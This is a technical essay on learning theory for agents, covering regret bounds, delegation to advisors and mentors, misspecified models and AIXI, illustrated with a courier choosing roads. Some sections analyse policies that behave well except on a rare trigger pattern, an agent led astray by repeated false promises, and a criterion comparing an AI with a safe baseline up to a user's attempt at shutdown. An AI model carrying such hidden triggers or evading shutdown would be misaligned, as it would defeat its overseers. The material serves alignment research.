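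Exploration helps because the transition probabilities are fixed, so what the agent learns stays true. The agent can estimate these probabilities from repeated visits to a state, just as the courier estimated the fixed mean losses of his roads. But the class is much larger than the class of bandits. If the courier's two means swap at random, with a probability of 0.001 each morning, the environment has two hidden states and each leads to the other. It therefore belongs to the class, and a learner for the class must handle it. The permanent swap on morning 601 still doesn't belong, because no policy leads back to the state before the swap.

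### Dividing by the prior weight

So far the learners have followed fixed exploration schedules. A Bayesian agent can instead work out how much exploration is worthwhile. Write B for its Bayesian regret, w(μ) for its prior weight on the true environment μ, and R(μ) for its normalised regret there. As before, dividing by a positive prior weight gives a bound:

R(μ) ≤ B/w(μ).

If a policy's Bayesian regret is 0.001 and the prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.01, the policy's regret in that environment is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if the policy has no regret in every other environment. If the prior gives the true environment a weight of zero, there is no bound on the policy's regret there.

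The forecaster's log-loss bound also got worse as the prior weight fell, but much more slowly. A weight of 0.01 allowed her 4.6 nats of excess loss over the whole run, which becomes negligible per observation as the run gets longer. Here the same weight multiplies the bound on average regret by 100 at every horizon, so the bound shrinks only if the Bayesian regret does.

If a countable class of environments is learnable, some learning rule's regret goes to zero in every member as γ approaches 1. The rule's Bayesian regret then also goes to zero, under any prior that gives every member positive weight. To see why, consider a finite set of environments large enough that the rest have a combined weight of at most 0.001. Normalised regret never exceeds 1, so the rest contribute at most 0.001 to the Bayesian regret. Because the set is finite, the rule's regret is below 0.001 in all of its environments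 once γ is close enough to 1. The Bayesian regret is then at most 0.002, and the same argument works for any smaller number in place of 0.001.

A Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so its Bayesian regret also goes to zero. Its regret in each environment μ in the class is at most its Bayesian regret divided by the fixed prior weight w(μ), so that regret goes to zero as well. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore learns any learnable countable class, provided its prior gives every member positive probability.

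This agent would avoid the mistake of the courier who never tries the hill road because he compares losses only for the day ahead. Suppose he carries enough parcels that one trip by the hill road shows which of his two hypotheses is true. His expected loss on that trip is 0.45 instead of 0.2, an increase of 0.25. With probability 0.1, he learns that the hill road reduces his loss by 0.2 every morning afterwards, so the expected reduction is 0.02 a morning. The trip is worthwhile if he has at least thirteen mornings left after it or, with discounting, if γ is above about 0.926.

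According to the essay, finding a Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to be practical. Theorists therefore prove most regret bounds for simpler algorithms such as UCB. The inequality holds for any policy, so it applies to these algorithms too.

### Delegating when a trap is possible

In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any action it tries. When traps are possible, an agent has to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. Kosoy's delegative learner does this with help from an advisor that avoids traps.

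The agent's N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor start out equally likely. At intervals, the agent uses a form of Thompson sampling. It draws a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and starts following the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose and observes what he does.

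The check works because the human advisor takes only safe actions, so any action he might take is safe, even if the agent hasn't seen him take it. Byrnes wrote in a draft of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that the agent restricts itself to actions it has seen the advisor take. Kosoy corrected him, saying the agent only needs to be fairly confident that the advisor could take the action in that state. That is why her bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

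The proof first bounds the Bayesian regret and then divides by the prior weight, which is 1/N for each of the N hypotheses. The final bound on normalised regret scales with the fourth root of 1 − γ and roughly with N^(3/2), so doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon about 64 times as long to keep the same bound. Over longer horizons, the agent delegates a smaller fraction of the time. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many.

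The guarantee requires the agent's list of hypotheses to include the true pair of environment and advisor. Suppose the hill road leads to the bad depot and the real advisor would never take it, but every hypothesis on the list gives him some chance of doing so. The agent will then regard the road as safe and may take it on the first morning without asking. This can be as harmful as having no advisor, because nothing the agent observes later can undo the damage.

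### A mentor whose policy the agent can learn

An agent with a mentor does not need a list of environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, and the aim is for total regret, not just average regret per round, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

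The agent must be able to apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. Plaut and his co-authors assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent does what the mentor would do for a similar input, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero provably has regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the others. In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and very few questions, the agent is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000,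 but after half a million of them, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. For a choice between two actions, simplicity can mean a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of actions. Policies of the form "act if the input is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy acts on the smaller of two inputs and refrains on the larger. With this measure of simplicity, the inputs must also be spread out, meaning that no region receives more than a fixed multiple of its share under a uniform distribution. If an adversary may choose each input exactly, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic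 learner when some policy in the class is always right, and it is infinite for threshold policies.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation to the class, and it lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It draws a policy according to these weights and takes the action that policy chooses, but asks for help if the mentor has never given that action as the answer for a sufficiently similar input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

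An example shows why the mentor's policy has to be in the class. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and there are a million rounds. The algorithm acts without help only when an input is within 0.0001 of an earlier question with the same answer. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 if L is 1, so the total risk is at most 0.01. But if every policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on a tenth of the inputs, the bound has to be calculated with about 100,000 mistakes. It rises to 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. This bound grows as the cube root of the horizon T, so a longer horizon makes it worse.

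The agent doesn't need a hypothesis about how dangerous its actions are. The algorithm never receives the risks as input, so the same guarantee holds for every assignment of risks that satisfies local generalization. The argument still assumes realizability, but for the mentor's policy instead of the environment. The tradeoff is a weaker comparator, since this agent approaches only its mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent approaches that of the best policy for the true environment.

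In their 2025 sequel on environments with irreversible changes, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that ends up at the bad depot while the mentor reaches the good one has regret close to T. They prove that this regret is at most T + 1 times the total risk added by the agent's mistakes. That total must therefore go to zero, or the bound would grow as fast as T.

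The paper explicitly assumes realizability, meaning that some policy in the known class always predicts the mentor's action. Under this assumption, the number of mistakes standard methods make stays constant or grows like ln T. Without it, the usual bound on mistakes beyond those of the best policy is of order √T, which the paper describes as too weak for sublinear regret in the final step. With realizability, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 but above 0.95 for n = 10, where the agent becomes independent very slowly.

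### Abstaining when there is no one to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent has no mentor. In each round it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a task policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile at one familiar input, the origin, and that the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs come independently from a fixed distribution.

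Trying every action once, as ordinary bandit algorithms do, can be disastrous here. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function, committing on the first round regardless of the input gives infinite expected regret. No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if all inputs lie at a distance of T, because a single trial might lose as much reward as the whole run could gain.

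The proposed algorithm never commits at a distance greater than ln T. For a million rounds, this limit is 13.8, so a trial can lose at most about 14 if L is 1. The limit in effect restores the low-stakes condition, because the algorithm doesn't commit where the condition might fail. Inside the limit, the algorithm divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful.

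For inputs on a line, its expected regret is at most of order T^(2/3)(ln T)², plus a term for the rewards it gives up by abstaining on distant inputs. The total is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. But because of the logarithms, the first term is about 1.9 million at a million rounds, before any constants, so the guarantee becomes informative only for much longer runs. Any given loss also becomes negligible over a long enough horizon, so the model contains no permanent traps like the courier's bad depot.

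This theorem requires the reward for committing to belong to a known class of functions, those that are positive at the origin and change by no more than L per unit of distance, although it uses no policy class and the agent needs no list of environments. The algorithm uses the value of L to decide when a cell is harmful, and its limit on the loss from a trial depends on the same assumption. If the true reward drops abruptly at a distance of 5, the agent will still commit the first time it meets an input there, and that one trial can lose more than everything it would otherwise have earned.

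## The same kind of learner outside its hypothesis class

The courier's explore-then-commit strategy failed when the two roads swapped their average losses, which none of his hypotheses allowed. This problem isn't limited to one crude strategy. A learner can have low regret throughout a large class of environments and still fail to behave sensibly outside it. Matolcsi gives three examples in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, none of which involves a trap.

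### Lights that alternate

Suppose the courier knows that a trip by the hill road always gives him a loss of 1 and a trip by the river road always gives him a loss of 0. Each evening he sees a red or green light at the depot that doesn't affect his losses. His hypothesis class contains only bandits, so under each hypothesis the probability of a red light depends only on the road he took that day.

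He follows an odd policy. He takes the hill road every morning until the lights first break their alternating pattern of red, green, red, green. After that, he always takes the river road.

If the lights are fair coin flips, he wastes the first morning for certain, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4 and so on, for an expected total of two mornings. He wastes slightly more if a light favours red, but never more than about 2.2 mornings on average in any bandit. His regret per morning therefore goes to zero in every member of the class, so by the usual definition he has learned the class. But if the lights alternate, he takes the hill road every morning, which is the worst he could do.

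He may keep taking the hill road even if the pattern of lights is slightly noisy. Suppose he takes it whenever at most a tenth of the neighbouring pairs of lights so far have had the same colour. If fair coin flips decide the colours, he wastes about three mornings on average. If the lights alternate except that one in a hundred shows the wrong colour, about 2 per cent of neighbouring pairs match, and he takes the hill road almost every morning.

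### Lights that follow the square-free numbers

Enlarging the hypothesis class fixes the failure for one pattern, but the same failure then occurs with another. For example, an environment with two states that lead to each other can produce alternating lights, so a courier who learns the class of finite-state communicating environments must do well when the lights alternate.

A number is *square-free* if no square larger than 1 divides it. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are square-free, while 4, 8 and 9 are not. In this example, the courier takes the hill road as long as the light has been green on every square-free day and red on every other day. No finite-state environment gives this endless pattern a positive probability. If one did, the probability it gave to the rest of the pattern would approach 1 as the days passed. Because it has only finitely many states, some state would give a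 probability above 1/2 to the rest of the pattern from two different days on. Two different sequences can't both have a probability above 1/2 from the same state, so the two continuations would be identical. The pattern would then eventually repeat in a cycle, which the square-free numbers never do.

Under every one of his hypotheses, the courier soon sees the lights break the square-free pattern, so his average regret goes to zero. But he wastes every morning if the lights do follow the square-free numbers, because none of his hypotheses allows for that.

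A similar policy exists for any countable class. If each hypothesis has a positive prior weight, we can define a sequence in which each light is the colour that is less likely under the resulting mixture, assuming that the courier has taken only the hill road so far. The mixture gives the first n lights of this sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so a hypothesis with weight w gives them at most 2⁻ⁿ/w. A courier who takes the hill road until the lights depart from the sequence wastes at most twelve mornings in expectation under a hypothesis with weight 1/1024, but he takes the hill road forever if the lights always follow the sequence. No prior can close this gap by including every sequence, since there are uncountably many and only countably many can have positive weight. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* draws the same conclusion from "no-free-lunch" theorems, which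 show that no learner succeeds in every environment.

If the trigger were an arbitrary string of a hundred random lights, there would be little to worry about, because the true environment would almost certainly never produce it. Matolcsi locates the danger in patterns that a real process could easily produce but that every hypothesis in the class treats as nearly impossible. (A partial hypothesis such as "every fourth light is red" can cover much of the square-free pattern, and infra-Bayesian agents make use of this.)

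### False promises in Morse code

A Bayes-optimal courier would not follow either of these policies, provided he knows that the lights don't depend on his choice of road and gives some weight to a hypothesis, such as fair coin flips, that allows every finite sequence of lights. After any history, switching from the hill road to the river road would then lower his expected loss, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. Twenty alternating lights have a probability of about one in a million if they are coin flips, so a policy that is only close to Bayes-optimal can still go wrong after seeing them. This limitation matters because exact Bayes-optimal policies are usually too hard to compute.

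Matolcsi's third example shows that even an exactly Bayes-optimal agent can fail if it isn't sure that the environment is oblivious. Suppose taking the hill road adds 0.1 to the day's loss and a red light adds 0.9. The courier's choice of road doesn't affect the lights, but he thinks it might. He discounts with γ = 0.99999, so most of the discounted weight falls on roughly the first 100,000 mornings.

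He spends the first thousand mornings experimenting and finds no connection between roads and lights. Then he notices that the lights have been spelling out a message in Morse code. According to the message, if he takes the hill road from morning 1,024 to morning 2,048, the next 1,024 lights will all be green. He does so, but the green lights don't come. According to a second message, the first was false, but he will get 2,048 green lights if he keeps to the hill road until morning 4,096. Each later message doubles both numbers.

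He complies because of his prior, which puts almost all its weight on a list of hypotheses. Under the nth hypothesis, which has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, the first n − 1 promises are false and the nth is true. His other hypotheses make a long Morse text so improbable that he soon disregards them. So however many promises have failed, he gives the next one a probability of about 1/2. About half the lights are normally red, so a green light saves him 0.45 on average, or 0.225 after allowing for the chance that the promise is false. That is more than the 0.1 he loses on each trip by the hill road.

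Only discounting eventually stops him. When a new message starts on morning t, the reward for that morning's trip is t mornings away, so he complies as long as 0.225γᵗ exceeds 0.1, or until t is about 81,000. The last message he obeys starts on morning 65,536 and keeps him on the hill road until morning 131,072. His normalised regret is about 0.07, compared with 0.1 if he took the hill road for ever. A longer life doesn't help, because he obeys more messages as γ approaches 1, and his regret stays above 0.05.

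None of his hypotheses contains a trap. Under each one, he loses a fixed number of green lights by ignoring the true promise, and this loss becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. The class is learnable and he learns it, but it doesn't include the true environment, in which every promise is false. If he had given that environment a weight of only 0.01, he would have stopped after seven false promises, however close γ was to 1.

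The alternating and square-free examples show a weakness in the regret criterion. It limits only the expected loss under each hypothesis, so it puts almost no restriction on what a policy does after a history that is very unlikely under every hypothesis. Low-regret policies can behave well or absurdly after such a history. In the Morse example, the fault lies in the courier's prior, which gives far too much weight to promises that come true. His policy is the best one available according to that prior, after every history he meets.

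Matolcsi calls this prior contrived. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, "the lights reward you for doing the opposite of what the message asks" should have about as much weight as "the lights reward you for obeying", and the two would tend to cancel. No one has yet proved that they cancel well enough to protect an agent that plans ahead.

### Would training produce such a policy?

Matolcsi questions why an agent would fail in the way his own first example describes. Nobody would write such a policy on purpose, and there is no apparent reason why a training process that rewards low loss would produce one. In a less technical account, *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, he concedes that real failures probably won't look like an agent that is sensible everywhere except on the square-free sequence.

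Matolcsi replies that he wants provable guarantees, and low regret on the class does not exclude these policies. Excluding them would require a second theorem about which of the many low-regret policies a training process selects. He mentions research on such "selection theorems" but doesn't rely on its results. The objection therefore gives a reason to expect better behaviour than the guarantee requires, but it doesn't change what the guarantee covers.

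The objection is also weaker for learners that nobody designed to fail. Explore-then-commit has no secret trigger, but it still failed when the two roads swapped. Research on linear models has found a similar failure in a widely used algorithm whose hypothesis class is only slightly wrong.

### A linear model that is almost right

A class that leaves out the truth may still contain something close to it. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) worked out how far a small error in the class causes only a small loss for a learner choosing among k actions. Each action comes with d numbers, called its *features*. For a courier choosing a route, these might include its length and number of junctions. The learner assumes that an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every action.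 The model has an error of ε if some choice of weights predicts every mean reward to within ε.

If ε is zero and there is no random noise, the learner can try d actions with linearly independent features once each, solve for the weights, and then calculate the reward of every other action, even if there are millions.

An error of 0.1 can eliminate this advantage. Suppose one action in a million gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma lets us give each action a unit vector of about 11,000 features so that any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1. A linear model that uses the rewarded action's features as its weights predicts exactly 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other. So whichever action is rewarded, some linear model is accurate to within 0.1. But the features are the same in every case, so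 they don't help the learner find the rewarded action. It needs about 500,000 trials on average, compared with 11,000 if the model were exact.

This argument comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, and Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz used it to find out what accuracy a learner can afford. For some sets of features, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

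½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²))

trials. With 1,000 features and a model error of 0.001, finding an action within 0.002 of the best can take at least 18 trillion trials. But for any set of 1,000 features, the learner can find an action within 0.092 of the best in fewer than 8,000 trials. In general, a loss of order ε√d is cheap to achieve, and a loss of order ε can require a number of trials that grows exponentially with d.

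The factor √d comes from extrapolation. The learner tries a small set of well-chosen actions and fits the weights by least squares. Its prediction for an untried action is a linear combination of the measured rewards. For the best choice of actions to try, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most about √d. If each measured reward differs from the linear model by ε, and these errors all push the prediction in the same direction, the prediction is off by up to about ε√d.

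This amplification does not occur in supervised learning, where a learner predicts outcomes for cases drawn from the same distribution as its training data. After n examples, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². But an agent picks its own cases, and it prefers those with the highest predictions. A model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about the action the agent chooses, so the agent needs a guarantee that the model isn't badly wrong about any single action.

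Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, gave a less pessimistic reading of the needle-in-a-haystack example. Its features can be constructed without knowing anything about the rewards, so they can't help the learner. With d features and k actions, such useless features can achieve an error of ε only if ε√d is at least √(8 ln k), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. If ε√d is at most 0.01, a learner can find an action within 0.25 of the best in a number of trials that does not depend on k. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, fewer than 2,800 trials are enough. A small error is therefore evidence that the features are informative when there are few of them, but may be no evidence when there are thousands.

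### Regret that never averages out

Over a run of n rounds with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n.

The first term is the regret from learning, and its average per round goes to zero. The second grows at least in proportion to n, so the average regret need not go to zero. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a learner whose model has 100 features and an error of 0.01 can lose 0.1 per round for as long as it relies on that model. With 10,000 features, the same error allows a loss of 1 per round, which is no guarantee at all if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

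They also prove that a better algorithm can't remove this term in general, because for some features every algorithm loses an amount of order ε√(d/log k) per round until it has had time to try about half the actions. In longer runs, the learner can ignore the features and test every action separately. It is then an ordinary bandit learner again, with a larger hypothesis class that contains the truth, and it has to explore for correspondingly longer.

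These bounds hold for an algorithm that repeatedly eliminates actions that look poor. When the available actions change from round to round, the usual algorithm is LinUCB, which adds UCB's shrinking margin to the linear model's predictions. Lattimore and colleagues found an example in which an arbitrarily small model error makes LinUCB fail.

In the first half of the run, the learner has only one option in each round, with features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even ones. The true weights are 1/2 and −1/2, so exactly linear rewards would be ε/2 and −ε/2. A deviation of ε turns these into −ε/2 and ε/2, and LinUCB infers weights of −1/2 and 1/2, with both signs wrong. In the second half, it chooses between an option with features (2, 1), which gives a reward of 0.5, and an option that gives zero. It predicts −0.5 for the better option. If the first half was long enough, the margin is too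 small to raise that estimate above zero, and LinUCB takes the zero-reward option in every remaining round.

The environment is artificial, but the algorithm is standard. LinUCB treats its many consistent observations as strong evidence about the weights because it assumes that the model is exact. A modified version that is given ε adds an extra margin for the model's error, and its regret is again a learning term plus a term of order εn√(d log n). In 2019, its inventors knew of no algorithm that achieved a similar bound without being given ε.

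### Sequences of decisions

In reinforcement learning, where each action affects the situation the agent faces next, a small error in the hypothesis class can do more damage. Du and colleagues consider a binary tree. The agent starts at the top and turns left or right at each junction, and only one of the many endpoints gives a reward of 1. The agent starts again after each attempt, so it can lose at most 1 per attempt and there are no traps. It has a complete map of the tree but doesn't know where the reward is.

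The agent also has features that predict, for every policy, the expected future reward of each action to within δ. Once δ is of order √(H/d) or larger, where H is the depth of the tree and d is the number of features, finding a policy within 1/2 of the best can take exponentially many attempts. For a tree with thirty levels, an error of 0.1 and about 33,000 features, the required number is comparable to 2³⁰, or about a billion. An earlier result for environments without randomness shows that a number of attempts polynomial in H and d would be enough if the features predicted the best policy's future rewards exactly. Du and colleagues stress this exponential gap between a perfect representation and a good one. They think the difficulty is likely to arise in practice, because almost any randomly chosen features produce a hard problem in their construction. Van Roy and Dong's reading applies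 here too, because random features contain no information about the reward.

Without a mentor, an agent may also need exponentially many examples to find the best policy, even if it knows the policy is in its class. Du and colleagues prove a second exponential bound for an agent whose class of simple linear policies contains the best policy exactly, with a clear margin between good and bad actions. Under a similar assumption, an agent that can watch an expert follow the best policy needs only polynomially many examples, because it can copy the expert. Plaut and his co-authors could therefore base their guarantees on a class of policies, since their agent can ask a mentor.

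The length of the agent's horizon also matters. For an agent that can try out any action in any situation on a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues prove a loss of order

ε√d/(1 − γ)²,

and they believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² can't be improved. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the model's error by 10,000. A value of γ closer to 1 improves the low-stakes guarantees but makes this bound worse, because an error in the estimated value of one situation feeds into the agent's decisions in all the situations that lead to it. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) gives a related lower bound for environments whose rewards and transitions are approximately linear. A task with H steps can be harder than H/2 separate misspecified bandit problems.

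### When the extra loss shrinks

Later work has mostly refined the error term and removed it only under extra assumptions. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies an agent that never needs to explore, because the random part of its environment does not respond to its actions. Even without exploration, the agent's regret over K attempts includes a term proportional to K times the model's error, which the paper describes as unavoidable in general.

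The amplification by √d is easier to avoid. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) covers a broader family of models, in which a quantity called the information gain takes the place of the dimension. Earlier bounds multiplied the error term by the square root of this quantity. For certain families in which a learner can fit the reward function region by region, the new bound reduces the term to ε per round, up to logarithmic factors. The courier would then lose roughly what he might naively expect from a model with an error of ε.

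*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) removes the linear term with a different assumption, under which the model's error for an action may grow with the gap between that action and the best one. For example, the model might misjudge an action that is 0.5 worse than the best by 0.05, but an action that is 0.01 worse by only 0.001. Regret then grows only as √T, as it does for a correct model. The assumption fits a model that is rough in general but accurate near the best action. It is still a substitute for realizability, because the model has to be exactly right about the best action, and a learner can't easily check this before finding that action.

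Most of these methods also need to know how wrong the model might be. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) considers a learner that tries to find all nearly optimal actions. If the learner knows an upper limit on the model's error, it can widen its margins by that limit times √d. The paper argues that a learner that knows the model is wrong, but not by how much, is no better off than one with no model. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) takes the same approach for an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy. Its proof adds the model's maximum error to the margin, so that the agent's estimates never fall below the true rewards. These methods replace realizability with the weaker assumption that the truth lies within a known distance of the class.

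### An agent too weak to model its user

A known distance is plausible for a courier's routes but much harder to justify for a model of a person's beliefs. Kosoy encountered this problem in one of her alignment proposals, in which an AI system learns through dialogue what its user knows and wants. Her main criterion was a regret bound requiring that, as γ approaches 1, the system do as well for the user as the best policy, judged by the user's own state of knowledge.

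She then objected that this criterion is not robust to scaling down, meaning that it may fail if the system is less capable than the theorem assumes. The criterion seems right if the system's prior includes an accurate model of the user's beliefs. But when those beliefs are too complex for the system to model accurately, realizability fails and the bound no longer applies. The system may still act effectively using partial models of those beliefs. Kosoy worries about an intermediate range of ability, where a system can cause a catastrophe but can't model its user well enough to avoid causing one.

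She therefore proposed a second criterion, to hold alongside the regret bound, which compares the learning system with a safe baseline policy. The comparison is defined for a possible future event, such as the user trying to shut the system down. In one case, the baseline policy is in charge until that event, and in the other the learning system is. After the event, the best policy by the user's values takes over in both cases. The system's *dangerousness* for that event is the expected utility of the first case minus that of the second. If it is zero or less, running the system leaves the user no worse off, on average, than running the baseline would. The switch to the best policy matters because a system might do no visible harm and yet destroy opportunities that a better successor could have used.

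Kosoy gave a reason to think that a system could meet this criterion without realizability. The system can draw questions at random from a fixed distribution, predict the user's answers and check them. Getting 300 in a row right gives about 95 per cent confidence that it would get fewer than 1 per cent of such questions wrong, whether or not its prior contains the user's beliefs. It could then restrict itself to actions that this evidence shows to be safe. If it can't find a model that predicts well enough, it could follow the baseline, which might make it of little use but would do no harm.

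This evidence is about average error on the sampled questions, and the linear examples show how an agent can seek out the rare cases where a model with a low average error is badly wrong. Kosoy's doubt was about the answers themselves, because a system can become confident about how the user would respond to a question without being able to test every argument that might later change the user's mind. She thought a worst-case bound on dangerousness might be impossible if a safe decision requires the user to hear the arguments on both sides first.

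## AIXI and Thompson sampling over all computable environments

An obvious response to misspecification is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes every plausible environment. The usual choice is the class of all environments that a computer program with access to random bits could simulate. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, connect this choice to the strong Church–Turing thesis, an unproven claim that the physical universe is computable, apart perhaps from true randomness. If the thesis is right, this class contains the true environment, whatever it is, so realizability holds. Even then, an agent that considers every environment in the class can act badly forever.

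### How AIXI chooses an action

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of a universally intelligent agent. Its prior extends Solomonoff's to environments that respond to the agent's actions. Like Solomonoff's, it gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The weight of an environment ν is written w(ν), and the resulting mixture is written ξ. Papers on AIXI use rewards instead of losses, so a courier's reward is the share of parcels that arrive on time.

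AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way. With two actions, two possible observations and ten rounds left, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible futures. AIXI starts with the last round and works out, for each history that could come before it, which action has the higher expected reward. It then does the same for the round before, and so on back to the present.

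The probabilities at each step reflect everything AIXI would have learned by then, so the calculation includes the value of information. AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it therefore stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### Optimal on average over its own prior

No policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI if we average over all computable environments with the weights w. Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial, because it is essentially the definition of AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's weights.

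Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has this property. For example, suppose a rival does better than the policy "always take the hill road" in some environment. Then the rival must take the river road after some history. The class contains an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the hill road next and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

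If the true environment has positive weight in AIXI's prior, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the correct value with probability 1. Its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong, because it never observes their results.

### A last trip by the hill road

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment, at least on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this. As Lattimore and Hutter report, he showed that no Bayesian agent, with Solomonoff's prior or any other fixed prior, can meet this standard in the class of all computable environments. The key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

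A much smaller class shows how this can happen. Suppose the river road always gives the courier a reward of 0.5. The hill road is closed, and trying it gives him 0, but it may reopen permanently on some morning k and give 1 from then on. He assigns a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that it never reopens and 2^(−k−1) to the hypothesis that it reopens on morning k. His discount rate is γ = 0.99.

If the road is still closed, he loses 0.5 by making the trip. If it has reopened, he gains 0.5 on that morning and every later one, which adds up to 50 after discounting. So the trip is worthwhile only if the probability that the road is open exceeds 1/101. After a failed trip on morning 7, the probability that it ever reopens is 1/129. Trips by the river road can't raise this probability, so he never tries the hill road again. A later failed trip would leave the probability lower still.

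A Bayes-optimal courier makes his last failed trip on the hill road well before morning 30. If the road reopens that morning, he never finds out, and he earns 0.5 a day less than he could for as long as he works. This happens even though the true hypothesis had a positive weight of 2⁻³¹ and there was no trap, since he could have changed roads on any morning.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem that a Bayes-optimal agent learns any learnable countable class. That theorem lets γ approach 1, and a more patient courier explores for longer, but for any fixed γ below 1 the courier still makes a last exploratory trip. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI anyway, because the class of all computable environments contains traps such as the two depots and so isn't learnable.

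In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau concludes that AIXI can be suboptimal in this sense even though its behaviour is still the most rational. The courier's case supports this conclusion. Given his prior and discount rate, another trip is a bad bet, and declining it leaves him worse off only in the one world where the trip would have turned out well.

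### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed how badly such an agent can do, which Orseau's result doesn't. They proved that with an unlucky prior, AIXI can imitate any computable policy that it expects to earn more than a tiny reward.

A new prior can be built from the ordinary mixture ξ and the policy "always take the hill road". It adds an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 from then on if the agent ever takes the river road. The new prior gives this environment, say, 1,024 times as much weight as ξ. Leike and Hutter call it a *dogmatic prior*.

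While the agent keeps to the hill road, the threatening environment and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however much data it collects. If it took the river road, it would expect an average reward of at most 1/1,025, because it is almost certain that it would get nothing. So if the agent expects to deliver even one parcel in a hundred on time by the hill road, it never tries the river road, which is the only action that could show it the threat is empty.

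Realizability still holds under a dogmatic prior, because the prior includes ξ and so gives every computable environment positive weight. Yet in a task that rewards the agent for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, though random guessing would get half right. In a bandit, it can make AIXI keep choosing any given action that has a positive expected reward.

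The same change of prior hardly affects a predictor. The new mixture gives every sequence of observations at least 1/1,025 of its old probability, so the predictor's total log loss rises by at most about 10 bits. A predictor receives the next observation regardless of its forecast, whereas AIXI's actions affect which observations it gets.

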